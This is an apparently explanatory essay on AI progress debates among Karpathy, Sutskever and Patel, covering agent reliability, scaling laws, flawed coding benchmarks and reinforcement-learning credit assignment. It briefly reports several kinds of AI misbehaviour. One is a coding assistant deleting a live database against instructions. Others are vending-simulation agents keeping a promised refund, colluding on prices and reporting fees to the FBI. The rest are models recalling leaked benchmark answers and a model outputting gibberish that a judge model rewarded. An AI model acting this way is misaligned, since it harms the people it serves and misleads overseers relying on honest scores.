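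Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. The tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes, and GAIA, which involves research using the web and files. Accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

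The details are more encouraging than the overall score. Recent models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating how often they would be right, but on GAIA they were no better than earlier models at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. Most coped well when a tool failed or returned its data in a new format, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

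Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more between runs. The way consistency is scored may also explain part of the result. An agent that never solves a task scores 1 for consistency on it, and if a better model solves it half the time, the score falls to 0. Some of the lack of progress in consistency could therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The study also used only 26 airline tasks, after removing faulty ones, and a single harness for each set of tasks. It is good evidence that reliability does not automatically follow from accuracy, but weaker evidence of how fast reliability is improving.

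### Do agents need as many nines as cars?

The 100-step calculation leaves out error correction, but agents can check their work. If an agent catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 37% to 90%. Retrying the whole task helps as much, since five independent attempts at 37% give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. METR's researchers had already noticed in 2025 that newer models adapted to their mistakes more often, while an older model tended to repeat failed actions.

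This is probably the best objection to the march of nines, but it needs two things that are often missing. The first is a way to identify the successful attempt. Automatic tests can do this in programming, but the GAIA results suggest that agents cannot yet do it reliably themselves. The second is that the attempts fail for different reasons, whereas an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

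When Patel questioned the comparison with cars, he suggested that driving was unusual because mistakes do so much harm. He put human drivers at about one mistake every seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy agreed that many jobs tolerate failure, including casual programming with AI, but he did not accept that software in general does. He said one error can expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". An agent also writes code so quickly that it would have seven years' worth of chances for error in much less time.

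Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told not to. They also note that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. The number of nines an agent needs therefore depends on how closely someone checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output and unacceptable when nobody does.

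Patel argued that another copy of a model is far cheaper than another car. Karpathy agreed almost entirely, replying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical, and he expected agents to spread faster for that reason. But he thought they would still face legal and insurance questions and public resistance. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for an agent.

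Patel's remaining objection was that self-driving engineers spent much of their decade teaching cars to perceive the world and handle odd situations with some common sense, and that language models can already do much of this. Putting them to work in a new field might be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was "not 100% sure" that he agreed. He accepted that language models are more general than driving software, and even that a narrow skill may be harder to build when it does not come from a general one. But he thought they were still too fallible, and had too many gaps, for anyone to assume that the remaining abilities would come without further work.

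Waymo's expansion supports Patel's view of what happens once a system works. Waymo had added seven of its ten cities in the year before March 2026, and it added four more by September. The expansion is weaker evidence of how long the first city should take, and when Karpathy spoke, no company had yet reached the equivalent of a first city with the kind of agent he had in mind.

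## Sutskever's claim that scaling gives way to research

Karpathy expected years of hard work on problems that researchers could already name, whereas Sutskever thought AI companies were still missing a key idea. He divided the recent history of AI into periods in his conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The years from 2012 to 2020 were an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked. From 2020 to 2025, in what he called the age of scaling, companies took one method and made it bigger. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

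Sutskever presented the dates as approximate, and a year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. He claimed that the next big advance would need a different kind of system, but he accepted that building the best system of any given kind would still take a lot of computing power.

Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits Sutskever with the idea that steadily larger models could bring huge leaps in ability, which led to OpenAI's GPT series. When Patel first interviewed him, while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, one section of the conversation was titled "New ideas are overrated". By November 2025, however, he was complaining that AI had more companies than ideas.

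### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. Researchers measure this by running the model on text kept out of its training and recording the probability it gives each correct next token. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

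In a common form, the law is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is the unpredictability that no model can remove from the text, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. The amount of training text has to grow along with C. Suppose α is 0.05. Using 100 times as much computation would then cut the part of the loss above E by 21%, and another hundredfold increase would cut what remained by 21% again.

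A company can therefore train some small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying for it. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study that made these laws widely known, and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

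Sutskever thought this explained why companies preferred scaling to research. An executive who buys more chips and data knows roughly what the company will get, while one who hires researchers and tells them to come up with something may get nothing. Scaling was so much safer as an investment that it "sucked out all the air in the room", and everyone started doing the same thing.

However, the formula predicts only the loss, not which new abilities a lower loss will bring. Even if it holds perfectly, a much larger model might not be much more useful.

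### Why bigger runs might not be enough

Sutskever's simplest reason was that pre-training will eventually run out of text. He didn't say when, or estimate how much text there is. In the same answer, he mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training for its Gemini models, and listed an improved version of pre-training among the things companies could try next. A shortage of text limits the current pre-training recipe, which researchers can change.

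He also doubted that scale alone would be enough, even if companies could keep increasing it. He said a system 100 times larger would certainly be different, but he did not believe that "everything would be transformed". He was judging from experience and offered no calculation.

Companies had already begun to put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and Sutskever had read on Twitter that they were putting more into it than into pre-training. A rollout can run to many thousands of steps, all of which cost money, and the model learns relatively little from each rollout. He was reluctant to call this scaling, and thought companies should ask whether they could use their computers more productively. One way might be to use a value function, which estimates part-way through a task how well it is going, but he thought this would only produce the same results faster.

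Sutskever thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text used in pre-training and knows much less than a model, but understands what they know more deeply and does not make the same mistakes. Patel pointed out that people also need less formal teaching. A junior researcher can learn by talking with a mentor and seeing the mentor's code, without anyone designing a series of automatically scored exercises.

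Scarce text and inefficient reinforcement learning would make progress expensive, but a company with enough money might overcome both. Spending more on larger models would not solve poor generalization if it persists at any size. Sutskever believed it would persist, based on a comparison with people.

### The argument from mathematics

People may learn some things quickly because evolution has prepared them. Sutskever accepted this for sight, hearing and movement. He recalled that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, even though he had spent most of his life at home and seen little of the world. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours builds on abilities that animals developed over hundreds of millions of years.

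Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have given people a special talent for them, yet people reliably learn to program from few examples. Sutskever concluded that people may simply have "better machine learning, period", and that a large stock of inherited knowledge probably does not explain the ability. Because people can learn this way, he also thought it must be possible to build a machine that does.

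The argument allows that evolution could have produced a very good general learning method, which people then applied to mathematics. But evolution could also have produced a collection of more specific abilities that mathematics happens to use, such as a sense of space, a memory for sequences and a talent for learning from other people. People also developed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit their own minds, and teachers have long worked on how to explain them. A model that learns the same subjects less efficiently might lack several of these advantages rather than a single principle.

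Sutskever himself also raised the possibility that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make matching people harder than he hoped. He still thought the comparison pointed to some principle of machine learning, about which he had "a lot of opinions". When Patel asked what it was, he said that companies no longer discuss all their ideas freely and that he could not talk about this one. Nobody outside his company can therefore test it or check whether other companies are already using it.

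### The clarification

Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever wrote on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder added this to the top of its report, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), and said he was walking back his comments about the end of scaling.

Sutskever had already made most of the points in his X post during the interview with Patel. He told Patel that current methods would continue to improve without becoming the kind of system he had in mind. But he also said that they would "go some distance and then peter out", which is hard to reconcile with the post. In the post, he clarified that he expected the improvement to continue.

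Many accounts of his view leave this out. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* summarizes it under the heading that the age of scaling "is over", and says he thinks returns have started to flatten.

The clarified claim is much harder to refute. Better models that still needed enormous amounts of training would be consistent with it. So would strong sales, since Sutskever thought that even companies whose methods had stalled could earn "stupendous revenue". He would be wrong if companies using the current approach produced a system that learned as efficiently and reliably as a person.

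### Pre-training after the interview

The best evidence on pre-training came almost exactly a year later, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss of the base models, which have been pre-trained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, on its own internal code.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
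|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | A level still ahead: further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

(The percentages assume natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.)

In their METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one at the later rate.

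In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka took the figures as confirmation from inside a major company that pre-training had not plateaued. Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Text may still run out, but that limit did not stop either company in the year after Sutskever spoke.

Pachocki's interpretation is close to the opposite of Sutskever's. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that reinforcement learning and similar methods then bring out what the model learned in pre-training. On this view, researchers can keep lowering the loss and see which abilities appear, and they don't need to look for a missing principle before expecting large advances.

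The results in mathematics are the strongest support for this. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says the breakthroughs began when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. That is 16% below GPT-4's figure, so a modest fall in loss can accompany a very large change in what a model does. The breakthroughs also mean that a system can do original mathematics even if it needs more training than people do to learn the subject. Sutskever's observation about how much training it needs is still correct, but fewer customers will care if the results are good enough.

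OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then caught up on scale and applied two years' worth of ordinary research at the same time. The poster treats this as the explanation to accept unless someone offers a better one, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

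If that is right, Sutskever's division between research and scaling is too sharp, because research and larger training runs each made the other more effective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that getting more out of the same computing power seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development. Sutskever was right that companies needed ideas as well as chips, but those ideas improved scaling, which he had expected to fall short.

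The loss figures have limits, some of which Pachocki lists. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its loss. Results on code may also not carry over to other text, since a company could lower its loss on code by training on more code. OpenAI also has a financial interest here, because its business depends on large computers remaining worth the money.

### What the Epoch index can show

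The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader test. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had put the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, so there was no slowdown after the interview.

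This is good evidence against a stall. A combined index is also less likely than any single benchmark to be skewed by one set of tasks becoming too easy. But its units are arbitrary, so a score of 167 does not mean Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

Before 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell slowly while the index rose quickly, probably because reinforcement learning drove much of the progress. In 2026 the loss began falling seven times faster, but the index kept rising at about the same rate. The two are not strictly comparable, since the index follows the best model from any company. Even so, the index is a poor guide to which part of training caused an improvement.

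A benchmark score is an even poorer guide to whether a learning principle is missing. Two models can have the same score even if one needed a thousand times as much training. A company could also raise a model's score by training it on every subject in the benchmarks, without making it any better at learning something new. To test Sutskever's claim, researchers would need to teach people and models the same unfamiliar skill from the same few examples, then change the task to see how well the skill carried over.

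Another of his expectations, that companies relying on the same approach would end up with very similar systems, fits the record better. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level on the index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But close competition is common in technology and does not show that both companies have missed something.

### Safe Superintelligence

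Sutskever's view of research also suits his business. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised investors and recruits "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". At the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals. A company in that position has better prospects if the next advance depends on an idea rather than on who owns the most computers.

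When Patel pressed him on this, Sutskever replied that rivals spend much of their money on sales staff, product features and serving customers, so the gap in research funding is smaller than it looks. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever answered that a larger company has to divide its computers among more projects.

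He also argued from history that new ideas do not need the largest machines. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small company might therefore find the right idea but still need a lot of computing power to show that it is right.

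In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI would be able to use Nvidia's new computing platform. Other investors have also backed research-focused AI companies. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 such companies founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

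This money shows that investors take the research argument seriously, but SSI has published nothing that would let anyone else judge it. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relayed an investor's statement that the company would launch its first model within days, and speculation that the model could update its weights as it read. No launch followed. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* later counted about $8 billion raised and roughly 50 employees, but no model, product or paper. It gave SSI an 8% chance of showing anything in 2026.

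## Why models pass tests and fail at real tasks

Sutskever told Patel about a strange weakness in the models. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model agrees but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model apologizes and brings back the first bug, and it can keep alternating between the two. Sutskever could not reconcile this with the same models' strong results on hard evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. He said the models' economic impact was "dramatically behind" their scores.

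He had two possible explanations. The "more whimsical" one was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, so they fail at basic things. The other was that companies may unintentionally model their training exercises on the evaluations. Companies didn't have to choose data for pre-training, because they used everything they had. For reinforcement learning, they have teams that invent exercises, and those teams want the next model to score well when it comes out. Patel said that if this was happening, the real cheats were the human researchers.

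Sutskever thought the skills models learn from this kind of training carry over badly to other work. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

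When Patel asked what the second student had in place of all that practice, Sutskever called it the "it" factor, which names the difference without explaining it. The comparison does show that a high score is weaker evidence of general ability when it took enormous preparation to get. It doesn't show that long practice does any damage, since someone who excels after 100 hours was probably more talented to begin with.

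There are also two more ordinary explanations, which concern the tests and not the models. Each of the five makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning makes models narrow | After this training, a model is worse at simple things that the training did not score |
| Companies model training tasks on evaluations | Scores are much higher on well-known evaluations than on new ones of equal difficulty |
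| Models generalize poorly | Extra training tasks help with similar tasks and hardly at all with others |
| The tests have leaked or score answers wrongly | Models can recite answers, and experts disagree with the marking |
| Real tasks have requirements that nobody states | Reviewers reject work that passes the tests, for reasons the tests do not cover |

### Faults in the tests

For much of 2024 and 2025, AI companies measured coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or request that has already been resolved. The model gets the report and the old code and writes a fix, which a program checks with tests the model has not seen, including those written for the human solution. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems for unfair ones. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*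 describes an unfair problem from the original collection, in which a test required the exact wording of a warning that contributors had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

The screening missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

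The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so little room was left for improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the release notes, that the parameter was added to the software around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one human solution, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled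 solutions. All three had evidently been trained on some of the problems, though this does not show how much the training raised their scores.

Leaked answers can help explain Sutskever's puzzle because they make test scores overstate what a model can do. Overly strict tests can't explain it, since they make scores too low. If strictness were the main fault, models would do better at real work than their scores suggest.

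OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

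OpenAI's count is higher partly because it includes tasks that are too easy. The engineers listed weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. That leaves about 25% with faults that would tend to make good solutions fail. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so some models must have passed tasks that the engineers considered unfair. They may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or had the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

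### Passing the tests but not the review

Even a fair test checks only part of what a software project needs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the developers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. Its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its proposed code changes and judged that none was good enough to accept as it stood.

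Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core functionality, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a patch, about a third of the time it takes to do the whole job by hand.

The 38% success rate is close to what the same model's results on METR's own tasks would lead us to expect. Its 50% time horizon on those tasks was 59 minutes, which gives a success rate of about 40% on a 1.3-hour task under Ord's half-life formula. With so few tasks, the close match is partly luck, but the model's ability to write working code seems to have carried over to real projects about as well as METR's measurements implied. The model fell short on everything else the projects required. METR had warned of something like this. Transformer's *Against the METR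 graph* quotes METR's researchers admitting that automatic scoring makes their tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements.

METR ran a larger experiment for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests, and the models' average score fell by 24 percentage points.

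Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem, so the tests had missed real errors as well as bad style. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found the quality of GPT-5's code much worse than that of the other two.

METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after the maintainer comments, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. But it also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and there is no good evidence on whether the gap has been growing or shrinking. Maintainer acceptance rose more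 slowly than test scores across the five models, but the difference was no longer significant once METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model when released.

Of the five explanations, unstated requirements have the clearest support. Some of these requirements may be impossible to state in full, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches their own projects had once accepted.

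### Loops in a vending business

These coding experiments cannot reproduce Sutskever's exchange between a programmer and a model, because the agent submits its work once and gets no reply. An agent has far more chances to respond to its own mistakes in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), where it runs a simulated vending machine business with $500 in cash and a fee of $2 a day. Ordering stock, filling the machine and setting prices are all easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. The model's worst run ended with $476, less than the starting $500.

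The collapses usually began when the agent read a supplier's email and tried to restock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. It only needed to check again later that day. Instead, one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, found that the daily fee was still being charged, and reported the charges to the FBI as theft. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of calling the tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

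The agents may stop making sales because the model's mistaken account of events stays in the text it reads and each new step builds on it. The same process could also keep a model alternating between two bugs. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation, but it seems more likely than a full context window. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Two other models stopped before they reached it.

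Their company, Andon Labs, later made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A run takes 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for a typical SWE-bench Pro task, according to an Andon Labs slide on the site of AI Engineer (2026).

Leading models now get through the year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a contest between three models, though competition makes that figure hard to compare with the others. An agent that usually gave up after a missed delivery could hardly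 earn this much. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, but no person has done so in the results reported here.

Some of the money came from behaviour that a real owner might not want. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. The simulation scores only the final bank balance, so it leaves out requirements that any shop would have, much as the coding tests do.

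In a tougher simulation, current models still manage a business poorly. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 180 simulated days. Orders take three days to arrive, and every visit to a machine costs money. Four of the five models tested finished behind a simple rule-based program for controlling stock. The five included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not GPT-6 Astra. The agents struggled to manage the stock they had committed to and to turn feedback into better policies. The simulated demand is based on sales from real machines, but customers' response to prices is assumed.

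Spectacular collapses therefore look uncommon among leading models in 2026, which is consistent with METR's observation a year earlier that newer models repeated failed actions less often. Leading models still show a milder fault, failing to change a policy that is not working. None of these evaluations measures how often coding models bring back a bug they have just removed, so that rate is unknown.

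### Narrow training or poor generalization

Sutskever's own explanations are harder to check. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks the training did not score, to find out whether the training makes it narrow. They would also have to train copies of the model on different sets of exercises and compare them on the same new tasks to find out how far the learning transfers. The evaluations above compare finished products, which differ in size, data and training all at once.

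METR's results fit a weak version of the narrowness claim. Reinforcement learning on code usually relies on automatic scores, so models should be best at what a program can check, and documentation is hard to check that way. But the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. If reinforcement learning necessarily made models careless about everything it did not score, code quality should have worsened as companies did more of it.

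SWE-bench Pro scores may have risen rapidly because companies modelled their training on the benchmark, because answers leaked, or because the models made real progress. Testing models on tasks that companies have not seen, or on paid freelance work where a client decides whether the result is acceptable, would help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks graded by experts, although these cost more.

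Patel pointed out that the fix depends on the cause. If models lack judgement because nobody trained them in it, companies can add exercises that reward judgement. If models generalize poorly, companies need a method that lets a model learn from one kind of task and improve at another. AutoVend doesn't clearly show poor generalization. Models that program well ran the business badly, but they were compared with a program designed for stock control, and a human programmer with no retail experience might have lost to it too.

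For coding, leaked answers and unstated requirements could account for much of the gap between scores and usefulness, and researchers have observed both directly. Neither explains the bug loop in Sutskever's example, because the programmer says exactly what is wrong each time and no benchmark is involved. The fault there has to lie in the model or in how it uses the conversation. Sutskever's conjectures about training and generalization address that failure, but nobody has yet shown that either is the cause.

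## Learning from outcomes and from experience

Sutskever suspected that reinforcement learning (RL) might be making models too single-minded. Karpathy complained that a model learns very little from each attempt. "Reinforcement learning is terrible", he told Patel, though he thought the earlier method of imitating people was much worse. Richard Sutton, who helped invent RL techniques, blames the underlying language model and thinks agents should learn from experience instead.

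### One score for a whole attempt

Karpathy's example was a maths problem with a known answer. The model makes 100 attempts, each of which may run to thousands of tokens, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If three attempts succeed, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make every token in those three attempts more likely.

Researchers call this kind of rule a policy gradient, because "policy" is their word for whatever chooses the next action, in this case the language model. For a single rollout, a common form is

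change in weights = η × (R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(token)

where R is the rollout's score and b is the average score over all attempts at the problem. The probability that the model gave to a token it produced is p(token), and ∇ log p(token) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. Σ adds up these directions over every token in the rollout, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change.

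The average score in the example is 0.03, so R − b is 0.97 for a success and −0.03 for a failure. Every token in a rollout gets the same multiplier, whether it was part of the key idea or part of a mistake that the model later abandoned. This rule therefore does not address the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which steps deserve the credit.

With enough rollouts the mistakes should cancel out, because a useless detour appears in failures as well as successes. But with only three successes, luck matters a great deal. Suppose 40% of attempts contain a detour that doesn't affect the result, including 39 of the 97 failures. If two of the three successes also contain it, the multipliers add up to 2 × 0.97 − 39 × 0.03 = 0.77, and the model becomes more likely to take the detour again. The chance that at least two of the three successes contain it is about 35%.

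Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He gave no figure for how narrow the straw is, but information theory supplies one. If attempts succeed with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At a 3% success rate this is 0.19 bits per rollout, and all 100 attempts together provide about 19 bits. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, that is about 0.00002 bits per token. In pre-training, a model that typically gives the correct token a 50% chance gets about one bit from each token of text, so 19 tokens of text supply as much information as the 100 attempts.

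Learning whether a proof works may be more useful than learning which synonym an author preferred, even if it provides fewer bits. But the formula shows why the difficulty of the problems matters. The score carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model never succeeds, R − b is zero for every rollout and it learns nothing.

Patel contrasted this with a woman who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded. She has learned a lot along the way, but not by doing more or less of everything she did over the decade. Karpathy agreed that people review their work and decide which parts went well, but he knew of no equivalent in the language models of the time. He still credited RL with finding solutions that a person might never think of.

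### Grading the steps

An obvious remedy, called process supervision, is to grade each step instead of only the final answer. Marking 50 steps right or wrong could provide up to 50 bits of information, more than 250 times as much as the single score in Karpathy's example.

A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but it cannot easily judge a partial solution. Companies therefore try using another language model as the judge. Karpathy described a training run in which the scores suddenly jumped, as if the model had solved every problem perfectly. But its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this had appeared in the judge's training data, and it gave the solutions full marks.

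Developers can add such nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses for the model to find. Karpathy guessed that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 rounds of updates but not for 100 or 1,000. Step-by-step grading therefore provides more information, but some of it is false, and the model gets better at exploiting the false part as training continues.

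Karpathy hoped for a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and produces new training examples. One problem is that a model's outputs are much less varied than they look. He said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes, and that ten reflections by a model on the same book chapter come out nearly identical. Training a model on too much of this material makes it worse. By October 2025 he had seen papers on the idea, but none had convinced him that it worked on a leading model.

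### Estimating progress along the way

Sutskever's preferred remedy was the value function, a running estimate of progress. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, he told Patel, a model that spends 1,000 steps on an idea and then finds it unpromising could learn not to start down that path, long before it has an answer to submit.

The usual way to do this is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton explained in Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Whenever the estimate rises or falls, the change serves as a reward or penalty for the step that caused it. One of the three successful maths attempts might go like this:

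| Point in the attempt | Estimated chance of success | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3% | |
| Chooses a promising method | 10% | +0.07 |
| Follows a false lead | 2% | −0.08 |
| Goes back and finds the key idea | 40% | +0.38 |
| Gives the correct answer | 100% | +0.60 |

The credits add up to 0.97, the multiplier that the simpler rule gave to every token in the attempt. The value function divides that amount among the steps, so the false lead now receives negative credit even though the attempt succeeded.

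This works only if the estimates are good. Patel raised an objection from the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model can take so many paths that it may be hard to learn how promising each one is, and in programming a wrong idea is often followed by a correction. Sutskever said this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that he fully expected companies to use value functions, if they were not doing so already. But he offered no working example, and he believed o1 and R1 had reached their results without a value function.

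Sutskever also saw a hint that value functions matter in a medical case he recalled reading about, in which brain damage had left a man without emotions. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions help steer a value function that evolution built into people, and he was not certain that pre-training would give a model an equivalent. One case recalled in conversation is suggestive, but it cannot establish what an AI agent needs.

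### The era of experience

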